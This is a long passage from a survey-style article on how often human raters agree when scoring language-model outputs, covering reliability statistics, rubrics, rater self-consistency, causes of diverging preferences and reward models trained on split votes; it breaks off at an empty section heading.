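The 0.67 for rationality isn't directly comparable to the 0.72 for psychological depth, because the 0.72 describes agreement between individual raters. By the same formula, the average of three such raters would have a reliability of about 0.89.

Raters agreed least on logic, which sounds like the most objective criterion. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle but forgets his money, then looks around the store for something else he can afford. Two raters gave the story the top score for logic. One of them explained that Evan might have forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still have his everyday money. The third rater gave it the lowest score because a person with no money cannot afford anything.

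Both readings of the story about Evan are defensible, and neither depends on liking the story. The raters disagreed about how much a reader should assume to make sense of it. An instruction to accept any story that could be true under some reasonable assumption would probably have resolved the disagreement. When Liu and colleagues reviewed other disagreements, they often found different but valid interpretations, such as whether a story began in a stable situation or in the middle of a disruption.

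The low figure for logic may also partly reflect a lack of variation, if most of the stories were logical.

Despite these disagreements, the human writers and the three models ranked in the same order by average score on all four criteria, with the human writers first. Raters may therefore give a fairly stable ranking of writers even when they often disagree about individual stories.

Agreement can also differ between studies that rate qualities with the same name. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chhun and colleagues in which the average of three raters had a reliability of 0.34 for empathy, 0.46 for engagement and 0.56 for complexity. For a single rater, the figures fall to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30. The students who rated psychological depth had alphas of 0.74, 0.70 and 0.74 for qualities with the same names. The two studies used different coefficients, and their stories, definitions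 and training may also have differed, but we can't say that empathy in a story is inherently easy or hard to agree about.

### Do rubrics and expertise help?

A rubric, which describes what each score means, could reduce disagreement by giving raters the same standard. The best test would be to have similar people rate the same stories with and without a rubric. None of the studies above did this, but an experiment with an LLM judge gives some indirect evidence.

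In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 36 people with writing backgrounds on a set of guidelines and had them score texts by nine language models from 1 to 5. They then showed an LLM judge pairs of these texts and checked whether it preferred the one that people had scored higher. When the models had written whole pieces from a short instruction, the judge matched the human order 92% of the time. This fell to 72% when the judge had no rubric, and to 56%, barely better than guessing, when it had no reference text, which was usually by a professional writer.

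Judging by the percentages, there may have been only 50 pairs per condition, but a fall from 92% to 56% is still unlikely to be chance. It suggests that an example of good writing can convey a standard better than a list of criteria can. People may benefit less from an example, since experienced readers already have examples in mind. The texts included reports and contracts as well as fiction and essays, so the experiment did not test only literary judgment.

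An example could also make raters agree for the wrong reason. They may all judge a story by how closely it resembles the polished example, and so mark down a good story written in another style.

The effect of expertise is harder to judge. Tutone and colleagues recruited both experts and laypeople but combined their scores to represent a broad range of readers, so their results do not show whether experts and laypeople preferred different stories.

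In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers and experts agreed barely more than chance would predict. They were judging answers with deliberate errors, so the experts may have noticed faults that the crowd missed. With stories, the two groups could also disagree because training had changed what the experts enjoyed.

To tell these possibilities apart, a study would need both groups to rate the same stories and explain their choices. It should measure agreement within each group as well as between them. If experts and lay readers each mostly agree among themselves but prefer different stories, combining their ratings would make both groups seem less consistent than they are. A developer would then have to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

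### Taste or unclear criteria?

Where the causes of disagreement can be traced, unclear criteria explain more of it than differences in taste do. The same three people agreed less about whether stories were logical than about whether their parts were connected, which differences in taste do not easily explain. In the example of Evan and the bicycle, the raters' explanations show that they applied the criterion differently.

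General criteria can also be unsuitable for some stories. As *Retell, Reward, Repeat* points out, a soothing bedtime story should not be suspenseful. One rater might give such a story a low score for suspense because it has none, while another might give it a high score because it has the right amount. In their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend developing measures of individual features of a narrative instead of a single measure of its quality.

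Better definitions don't always produce agreement, though. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* had detailed explanations of every question and had to justify each answer, yet they agreed little about stories from the same source. Some of that disagreement may reflect taste. But experts with the same taste could also have set different standards for a yes, such as how skilful a metaphor must be to count as sophisticated. Yes/no answers cannot distinguish these explanations.

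More precise criteria may also leave out what readers care about. Narrativity is easier to define than quality because it depends on which stages a story contains, but a story can contain all of them and still be dull. A project that narrows its questions until raters agree may get reliable scores that do not predict which stories people want to read.

Taste probably matters most when raters have to choose a favourite from several competent stories. Such choices may be more common now than in 2023, since newer models' stories score about as well as amateur writing from Reddit. When stories differ greatly in quality, raters can agree closely even on which they personally prefer, so it is too broad to say that people agree little about creative work.

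## Task differences measured within one study

Five students scoring short stories for psychological depth reached an alpha of 0.72, while experts comparing research reports gave the same verdict only 55% of the time. These results don't show that people agree more about fiction than about computer science, because the studies also differed in other ways that could affect agreement. The students had practised with shared definitions and read stories of very uneven quality. The experts ranked reports by personal preference and could declare ties.

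Instructions alone can have a large effect on how often raters agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle both images and text, had three people judge each answer. Revised instructions, which told raters among other things to focus on major errors and omissions, raised the share of answers on which all three agreed about correctness from 61% to 75%. Agreement in two studies of the same task could therefore differ by 14 percentage points because one had clearer instructions.

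### Agreement varies widely within a single task

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, gathered 20 existing datasets of human judgments into a collection called JUDGE-BENCH. Where they had several people's ratings of the same items, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which ranged from 0.08 to 1.0. Some of the widest differences are between datasets for the same kind of task:

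| Task | Dataset | What raters judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | WMT 2020, English to German | Quality, from 0 to 6 | 0.50 |
| Translation | WMT 2020, Chinese to English | Quality, from 0 to 6 | 0.09 |
| News summaries | QAGS | Whether the summary matched the facts in the article | 0.49 |
| News summaries | NewsRoom | Informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence | 0.11 |
| Conversation | Persona Chat | Six qualities of a reply | 0.33 |
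| Conversation | Topical Chat | The same six qualities | 0.08 |

Professional translators rated both sets of translations on the same scale, but alpha was more than five times as high for the German set as for the Chinese set. The Chinese figure is almost the same as the Topical Chat figure, so a researcher who compared only the German set with Topical Chat might mistakenly conclude that people agree about translation and disagree about conversation.

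The alpha of 1.0 comes from judgments of whether a model's reasoning about a logic problem was sound. Logic problems have definite answers, but complete agreement is rare even on factual tasks, so the raters may have resolved their disagreements before the labels were published.

Bavaresco and colleagues also estimate an upper bound for LLM judges by correlating one person's scores with the average of everyone's scores. These bounds make agreement look much higher than alpha does. For NewsRoom, the bound is 0.62, while alpha is 0.11. But each person's score is part of the average. With three raters, even random scores would correlate with the average at about 0.58 (1/√3), so a bound of 0.62 is compatible with almost no agreement.

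### Eleven kinds of request

A fair comparison needs the same raters and the same rating format for every task. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) come close to this for pairwise comparisons in *HREF*. They collected 438 requests in 11 categories and, for each request, sampled answers from four models in a pool of 32. Raters compared every answer with one from the same baseline model, Llama-3.1-405B. The 16 raters were native English speakers with degrees, and each had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly in a qualifying test. Four raters judged each of the 1,752 pairs, taking about three minutes per judgment. They declared a tie only 4.9% of the time.

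Lyu and colleagues measured how often one rater's choice matched the most common choice among the other three. If no rater calls the outputs tied, a 4–0 vote scores 100%, a 3–1 vote 75% and a 2–2 vote zero. Raters choosing at random would average 50%.

| Category | Example | One rater matched the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over numerical data | Calculate a rise in sales from a table | 74.3% |
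| Extraction | List the sizes of ticks given in a passage | 73.8% |
| Closed QA | Answer a question from a supplied passage | 71.9% |
| Fact checking | Name the most cited AI papers of 2022 | 71.0% |
| Rewriting | Put a sentence into the active voice | 69.9% |
| Classification | Decide if a poem's title sounds childish | 69.8% |
| Generation | Write a poem about tacos | 66.3% |
| Summarization | Summarize a passage in one sentence | 63.4% |
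| Multi-document synthesis | Judge a restaurant from several reviews | 62.8% |
| Brainstorming | Say what to look for when buying a car | 62.6% |
| Open QA | Say whether tomatoes contain MSG | 59.5% |

The categories average about 160 pairs each, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The order of neighbouring categories therefore means little, but the 15-point difference between the top and bottom categories is probably too large to be due to chance.

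Factual questions fall at both ends of the table. In closed QA, the request contains the passage with the answer, so raters could check both responses against it. In open QA, they had to know the answer or look it up. This fits the evidence from claim-level checking, where raters often agreed when they had a source to compare with each claim.

Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern differently. They group open QA with brainstorming, summarization and multi-document synthesis as tasks where answers can differ in content, detail and tone, and raters weigh these qualities differently. These four categories average 62%, compared with 72% for the four they describe as easy to verify (closed QA, extraction, classification and numerical reasoning). But a rater could also verify whether tomatoes contain MSG, so the low figure for open QA doesn't fit this division well.

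Raters may have found both answers to such questions correct and chosen between them for other reasons, such as length. On open QA, always picking the shorter answer would have matched the majority of three raters 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than a fourth person did.

Creative requests are in the middle of the table. Raters agreed more about generation than about open QA, although the seven-point difference could be due to chance. The generation category mixes poems with other kinds of writing, so its figure may not apply to fiction alone.

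### Six benchmarks scored by the same people

Results for single-output scores are similarly mixed. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same 12 graduate students score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The students scored every item on three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100), in sessions about a week or more apart, and could give fractional scores.

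Li and colleagues report the intraclass correlation for the average of all 12 raters. Like the reliability formula used for story ratings, it compares differences between items with the total variation in scores. As with the three-rater averages for stories, the panel's figure is higher than a single rater's, which is

r₁ = r₁₂ / (12 − 11r₁₂)

where r₁₂ is the figure for the panel. The table gives the panel's reliability, with one rater's in brackets:

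| Benchmark and task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B: similarity of two sentences | 0.98 (0.79) | 0.95 (0.62) | 0.98 (0.77) |
| ToxiGen: toxicity of a text | 0.95 (0.63) | 0.93 (0.53) | 0.94 (0.58) |
| MoralChoice: quality of a moral decision | 0.95 (0.61) | 0.95 (0.60) | 0.95 (0.60) |
| SummEval: quality of a news summary | 0.93 (0.53) | 0.94 (0.58) | 0.96 (0.68) |
| MT-Bench: quality of a chat answer | 0.90 (0.43) | 0.90 (0.42) | 0.86 (0.34) |
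| TruthfulQA: truthfulness of an answer | 0.88 (0.38) | 0.83 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.28) |

On all three scales, raters agreed least about whether answers were true. Li and colleagues note that answers to questions like TruthfulQA's about what is underneath Denver Airport are hard to score without reference information. Raters agreed more about news summaries than about truth on every scale, and more about summaries than about toxicity on two of the three, although Li and colleagues class summaries as subjective and toxicity as objective-like.

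With 25 items per benchmark, the single-rater figures in the middle of the table could easily be off by 0.15, so TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are too close to tell apart. The difference between TruthfulQA and sentence similarity, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues compare a panel of 12 people with a panel of only six LLM judges, which makes the results for the models easy to misread. On TruthfulQA, the panel of people is more reliable (0.88 against 0.82), but after adjusting for the number of judges, one model is more reliable than one person (0.43 against 0.38). On summaries, the models agree much less than people do even after the adjustment (0.18 against 0.53), so disagreement among models on a task doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree on it too.

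The six benchmarks also differ in how much their items vary. On the 0–5 scale, the average human score and the average model score differed by about 0.43 points for MT-Bench and 0.65 for ToxiGen. Yet the intraclass correlation between people and models was lower for MT-Bench (0.52) than for ToxiGen (0.86). A larger difference in points can accompany a higher correlation when the items vary widely. ToxiGen's items range from harmless to extremely toxic, while most chat answers deserve similar scores.

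Mixing the benchmarks has the same effect. When Li and colleagues analysed all 150 items together on the 0–5 scale, the panel's reliability was 0.957, equivalent to 0.65 for one rater. The six separate single-rater figures average 0.56. Both calculations use the same raters and scores, but the pooled data also include differences between benchmarks, such as toxic texts getting different scores from good summaries.

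### A picture, a message and a joke

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) collected work that people made with a language model's help. Participants tried to reproduce a target image, wrote a message to an employer and invented funny phrases from sets of letters. Three raters scored 54 submissions per task from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.387 for images, 0.280 for messages and 0.226 for funny phrases.

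Morabito and colleagues attribute this order to subjectivity, because raters could compare an image with its target but had to decide for themselves what was funny. This is plausible, but 54 submissions are too few to establish differences of this size. The raters also changed between tasks, since each group of three came from a pool of five. The messages may have varied little in quality too, because participants stayed close to the models' drafts, which already met most of the requirements.

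GPT-5's scores also matched the raters' average best for images, with a correlation of 0.575, and worst for the funny phrases, at 0.156. Morabito and colleagues attribute the weaker match to the subjective tasks rather than the judge, but disagreement among people explains only a small part of the gap. Averaging three raters' scores removes some of their disagreement. If two raters of the funny phrases correlate at 0.226, a perfect judge could reach about 0.68 against the average of three, compared with 0.81 for images.

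### General, science, code and multilingual prompts

HelpSteer3-Preference reports separate kappas for four kinds of prompt. These kappas are higher because of Wang and colleagues' filtering, but they can still show how the spread of preferences affects a comparison between tasks.

In quadratic-weighted kappa, the average squared difference expected by chance is twice the variance of the ratings, so the actual difference is roughly

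average squared difference = (1 − κ) × 2 × variance

| Prompts | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of preferences | Estimated average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 2.04 | 0.87 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.894 | 2.06 | 0.90 |
| Code | 0.897 | 1.92 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 1.70 | 0.83 |

Raters differed by about as much on multilingual prompts as on general prompts. Kappa was lowest for multilingual prompts because preferences on them were less spread out. The last column is approximate because the published spread describes averages of three ratings. The filtering also limited how far apart the remaining ratings could be, so raters may not have agreed equally often on the two types of prompt before filtering.

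Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker preferences on multilingual prompts. Scale AI managed the raters for the other three groups and may have encouraged stronger judgments than Translated, which managed the multilingual raters. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between models. They came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023. But the code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and raters often expressed strong preferences about the answers, so the prompts' age can't be the whole explanation.

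The nearly identical kappas for the first three groups are only weak evidence that the subject makes no difference to agreement. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed software engineering experience. If science and code are harder to judge, this expertise may have offset the difficulty.

### Separating the task from the quality gap

Raters can agree more often on mathematics than on poetry even if they are equally reliable on both, because more of the mathematics pairs have obvious differences in quality. Suppose that in half of the mathematics pairs, one answer is right and the other is wrong, which we represent as a quality gap of 3 in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the other half, both answers are equally good. Two raters will agree on 91% of the first half and 50% of the second, or about 70% overall. If every pair of poems has a gap of 1, they will agree on 61%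 of those.

Better models could reverse the result. If both mathematics answers are equally good in 80% of pairs, agreement on mathematics falls to 58%, lower than for poetry, even though the raters have not changed. A ranking of tasks by agreement may therefore become outdated as models improve at some tasks faster than others.

A modest difference in quality gaps could also produce the whole range in Lyu and colleagues' data. If all pairs within a category were equally hard and nobody declared ties, the 59.5% for open QA would correspond to a gap of about 0.76, and the 74.3% for numerical reasoning to a gap of about 1.41. Two raters would then agree on 57% of open QA pairs and 68% of numerical ones. We can't tell from these figures whether the numerical reasoning answers differed more in quality or the raters made fewer errors on them.

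Comparing every answer with the same baseline model does not solve this problem, because the baseline's lead can vary by task. Lyu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about that lead. They used automatic judges to compare 37 models with the baseline on a larger set of requests. The models' win rates, with ties counted as half a win, averaged 23% for brainstorming and 39% for numerical reasoning. The baseline apparently had a larger lead in brainstorming, yet people agreed less on that task.

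This suggests that a larger lead for the baseline does not explain the higher agreement on numerical reasoning. But average win rates are a poor guide to individual pairs, as the results for evenly matched models on MT-bench showed. The automatic judges may also have registered large differences in brainstorming where people saw small ones.

None of these studies compares agreement across tasks at the same quality gap between paired outputs. Matching pairs with equally lopsided votes would not fix this alone, because the split in votes depends on the size of the gap relative to the raters' errors. Matching on votes would therefore remove the difference in reliability that the comparison was meant to find.

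An independent measure of quality would help. For mathematics, a researcher could use an answer key to select pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Poetry has no answer key, and although a researcher could damage poems deliberately, perhaps by removing a stanza, they would have no common unit for comparing the seriousness of a missing stanza and a wrong sum.

Repeated ratings could answer the narrower question of whether raters have lasting differences on a task, without requiring equal gaps. Suppose raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time on both mathematics and poetry, but agree with one another 80% of the time on mathematics and only 60% on poetry. Random errors would lower both kinds of agreement equally, so the lower agreement between raters on poetry must come from lasting differences between them. The students recruited by Li and colleagues scored every item three times,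 so their scores could be used for a version of this test, although the scale changed between sessions, which would add some inconsistency.

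## Why raters split: mistakes, unclear requests and differing preferences

Two raters may choose opposite outputs because they want different things, because one of them misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, or because the request was unclear. In one prompt from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated pairs, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other shows a command line followed by a question about what to do next. The user could have wanted either, so two careful raters with the same preferences might still choose differently.

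Mistakes, unclear requests and differing preferences need different remedies. Extra raters can outvote a mistake and a clearer request can settle an ambiguity, but neither will make raters who like short answers prefer long ones. Mistakes change more votes when the outputs are close in quality, and tired raters may make more mistakes.

### What repeat ratings can show

Asking people to judge the same pair again helps to separate slips from lasting differences. Suppose that a rater who judged a pair many times would choose output A with probability q, and that q varies between raters. For that pair,

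self-consistency − agreement between raters = 2 × variance of q

If a rater chooses the first of two outputs with probability q, they make the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)², or 1 − 2q + 2q². Replacing q with its average across raters gives the probability that two different raters agree. The average of q² exceeds the square of the average q by the variance of q, so the probability that a rater repeats a choice is, on average, higher than the probability that two raters agree by twice that variance.

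The difference is zero if slips explain all the disagreement. For a given level of agreement between raters, it is largest when each rater always repeats their own choice.

A lasting disagreement can come from a mistake or an unclear request as well as from a difference in taste. Someone who believes a false claim will probably still believe it next week, and someone who reads an ambiguous request one way may read it the same way again. To identify these cases, a project has to ask raters for their reasons, or correct the claim or rewrite the request and see whether the disagreement disappears. Raters may also remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

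### How often raters repeat their own judgments

Published figures for self-consistency come mostly from small samples. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants chose the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases (68%). A rater who had an 80% chance of picking their favourite each time, on every pair, would repeat their choice at the same rate. Some of the other 24 cases may not have been reversals, because switching from a preference to "about the same" apparently counted as inconsistent. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so there were no other raters' votes to compare with theirs.

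*Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) has data on how often raters agreed with themselves and with each other. Raters compared sets of cause-and-effect statements extracted from texts, following written rules such as avoiding concepts that are not in the text. They repeated their own choices 90.5% of the time. The published vote splits are consistent with a panel of seven raters who were unanimous on half the samples, and they imply that two raters agreed about 79% of the time. By the formula, the 11-point difference means that the variance of q was about 0.06, so the raters had some lasting differences despite the rules. But 90.5% would result from 19 matches in 21 repeats, and if there were so few repeats, the difference could be chance.

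Raters were also fairly consistent in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026). They gave repeated questions the same score 82% of the time (weighted kappa 0.69), but only five questions were repeated.

Spotting faults consistently can be hard. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had experts tag errors twice in 90 audio descriptions, which are spoken accounts of what is on screen for blind viewers. In Italian, kappa between the two passes ranged from 0.66 for English wording to 0.19 for missing names. When experts marked a missing name on the first pass, they marked it again only a third of the time. Taste is unlikely to explain this. Some experts may have overlooked the fault on one pass, while others may have noticed it both times but chosen a different tag from the 24 available.

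Other results suggest that raters have lasting differences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two model responses were, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. It reports that each person's ratings were highly stable, but Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form. Raters apparently had their own settled ideas of what makes two meanings similar. The same may not be true of preferences, since people were rating similarity rather than quality.

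Researchers can also look for lasting differences between raters without repeat ratings, by checking whether the same raters agree with one another across many items. Random mistakes would not produce that pattern. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), raters' stable individual tendencies and consistent alignments with one another explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. Among the physicians in HealthBench, however, differences in general strictness explained little of the disagreement.

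### Ten causes of diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, examines why raters split in two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of outputs. They chose an output or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, scoring each output's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from these scores, counting a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant. Because the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, the researchers used the full set of individual ratings.

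A pair counts as diverging if raters preferred opposite outputs, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

A larger panel is more likely to contain a dissenter, so the 39% is not the chance that two raters disagree. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing the better output, two raters will split on 32% of pairs and a panel of four on 59%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and rating formats, so the higher share in MultiPref does not show that its raters had more varied preferences.

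The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, assigning one or more causes to each pair. Their agreement on the exact set of causes, measured by kappa, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Measured by alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, it was 0.68 and 0.62.

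| Cause | What differed | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Interpretation of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of lists, headings and paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Creative style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Level of expertise assumed | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Handling of safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
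| Capabilities | Claims that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether the model answered at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | The way the model refused | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or defective content | 14% | 24% |

The shares total just over 160% in each dataset, so a diverging pair had about 1.6 causes on average. Because each dataset had at most 150 hand-labelled pairs, the largest shares could be off by eight percentage points or more.

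In one example, raters split over style when comparing two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other explained in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. In another example, raters split over refusal when the prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One model refused, and the other called the question fascinating and began to answer it.

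Disagreements about style are not always clearly separate from those caused by an unclear request. The person asking about necklaces did not say how long the answer should be, so raters had to guess whether they wanted a quick opinion or a guide. Some raters may prefer short answers in general, while others may have thought this question deserved one. If the person had asked for a one-sentence answer, both groups would probably have agreed.

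### Could slips explain the splits?

The study concludes that individual preferences, not mistakes by raters, cause most of the disagreement, but its method cannot rule out rater mistakes as a major cause. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the outputs, which raters may miss or judge more or less harshly. There is no category for misclicks or hurried reading, because neither can be detected from the text.

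The researchers also inferred the causes from the outputs, without asking the raters. When raters split over two answers of different lengths, length could plausibly be the cause, but raters often agree about such pairs too. Comparing the splits with pairs on which everyone agreed would show whether differences in length are more common among the splits. Having the raters judge the same pairs again would show how many dissenters change their votes.

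The ten people in the memory study repeated their own choice 68% of the time, which is what we would expect if each had an 80% chance of picking their favourite. Four raters who were that inconsistent would split on 59% of pairs even if they all had the same favourites, well above the 39% in MultiPref. This calculation leaves out ties and the exclusion of slight preferences, but it shows that ordinary inconsistency could produce many split votes.

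Strong preferences for opposite outputs are harder to explain as mistakes, because a rater would have to misjudge a pair badly to create such a split. In 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs set aside for testing, at least one rater significantly preferred one output while at least one other significantly preferred the alternative.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) also provides some evidence that raters split because their preferences differ. Seven people agreed more often about particular attributes of two answers than about which answer was better. If raters agree that one answer is more detailed but not that it is better, they probably value detail differently. The comparison covers only 23 selected cases, so the size of this gap in agreement may not be typical.

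### What reward models learn from split votes

On a pair that divides people, a Bradley-Terry reward model should put each output's chance of winning near 50%. *Diverging Preferences* tested this with reward models built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers trained some on the majority verdict for each pair and others on every individual vote. The table gives the average probability that the models assigned to the output they favoured:

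| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Raters diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models favoured one output about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. They were less confident about ties, so they could partly detect when outputs were similar in quality, but they did not account for people disagreeing about very different outputs. Training on every vote should have helped, since a 60–40 split trains a model towards a probability of 0.6, but it lowered the models' confidence on pairs where raters agreed as well.

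A reward model may give almost the same reward for following the majority's taste as for avoiding an answer that everyone disliked. If 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, a language model trained with such a reward model may learn to give everyone detailed answers.

The study's alternative, a distributional reward model, predicts an average reward for each output and a spread around it. A difference in reward between two outputs counts as a tie if it is less than 0.5 in either direction, a slight preference if it is 0.5 to 1.5 and a significant preference if it is larger. Suppose output A leads by 1 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, about 23% of raters prefer B and 60% prefer A.

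The researchers measured how well each model could pick out pairs with significantly diverging preferences. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair of the other kind, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Reward model | MultiPref: predicts votes | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: predicts votes | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
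| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The model with a spread identified divisive pairs better than chance and predicted individual votes as well as the standard model did. The 0.16 improvement on MultiPref is useful, but the model still ranks the wrong pair as more divisive almost four times in ten. A developer could use it to choose which pairs should get more ratings, but it isn't accurate enough to replace those ratings.

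On MultiPref, an LLM judge chose a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided human raters and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. This can penalise a model that handles unclear requests reasonably. When a request had several possible meanings, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered more than one meaning, and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify. A developer who taught a model to ask for clarification would see its score fall, even if many users preferred being asked.

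### Are the same outputs contested in both formats?

If raters disagree about outputs because of what the outputs contain, they should disagree about the same ones whether they score them singly or compare them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper for CoMeDi, a workshop on disagreement in language data. They took 720 pairs of outputs from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science scored each output from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the two outputs in each pair. Two students judged each item, and the same students used both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation.

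Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but raters disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two raters were at least three points apart. In comparisons, this meant that one rater found one output much better while the other rater preferred the other output. The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, and the sizes of the disagreements in the two formats had a correlation of 0.2.

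Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the item. Different formats, such as scoring each output or choosing between two, can expose different disagreements. Suppose one rater gives two outputs a 5 and a 4, and another gives them a 2 and a 1. Their scores are far apart, but they prefer the same output. If the first rater instead gives a 4 and a 2, and the second a 3 and a 4, their scores for each output are closer, but they prefer opposite outputs.

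However, two raters are too few to show which items are ambiguous. Suppose the same items are contested in both formats, but two raters disagree sharply on each one only half the time. If those disagreements occur independently, the overlap will be 0.5 even though the format makes no difference. To separate the effect of format from chance, the students would have had to repeat the task in the same format. The measured overlap of 0.25 is still about twice what unrelated sets would produce, so some items do seem to be contested in both formats.

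The low overlap counts against the idea that lasting preferences cause most strong disagreements, because the same two people judged each item both times. If one always wanted caution and the other always wanted directness, they should often have disagreed again. Each student's pairwise choice matched the preference implied by their own single scores only 60% of the time, with ties counted as a separate answer, while two different students' pairwise choices agreed 59% of the time. The kappas differ more, at 0.50 for the same student across formats and 0.40 for different students, so some differences between students probably did last. But mistakes or the change of format must account for much of the inconsistency.

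### Should a project keep disagreement or reduce it?

Many datasets keep only the majority vote, which treats dissent as error. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the term "variation" over "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that opposing views cannot all be valid. On this view, reducing a 60–40 vote about an answer's length to a single winner discards information. A developer who knows the split could offer two styles or let the user choose.

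Reducing disagreement makes the most sense when raters have missed something they could have checked. In Multimodal RewardBench, clearer instructions made raters agree more often about correctness. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models, people working without language model tools matched a set of verified labels 81% of the time, while a process that combined people, language models and retrieved examples matched them 93% of the time. The project also reports that reward models performed better on benchmarks after training on data collected under clear protocols. But a benchmark that accepts only one winner per pair would not show whether those models had stopped reflecting a preference that many people hold.

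Higher agreement can also come from replacing raters' opinions with a rule. If the instructions tell everyone to prefer shorter answers, agreement about verbosity will rise, but the votes will show only what the instructions' author wanted. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give an example from research on television violence. Researchers wrote detailed rules that produced high agreement, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would have accepted.

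Kraus and Kroll propose handling disagreement differently depending on the task. Differences are noise when raters count how often a name appears in a document, because there is one right answer, but may be worth keeping when raters identify sexist language, because that judgment draws on their experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and clear instructions even for subjective tasks, because raters make mistakes on those too, but warn against trying to define every vague concept.

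Their division works less well for ordinary chat answers, where a single pair can involve a wrong date, a difference in detail and an ambiguous request. It makes more sense to ask raters for their reasons and have them rate a sample of split pairs again. If dissenters change their minds when they notice the wrong date, the project can correct their votes. If they repeat their choice and explain that they want less detail, outvoting them would discard a real preference.

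Unclear requests need more care, because a project can rewrite its own instructions but not the prompts that users will send. Raters would agree more about the PostgreSQL answers if the project told them which meaning to assume, but a model trained on their ratings would learn to guess that meaning. The split vote here is useful evidence that the model should ask the user which meaning they intended.

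## How ratings change during a long session

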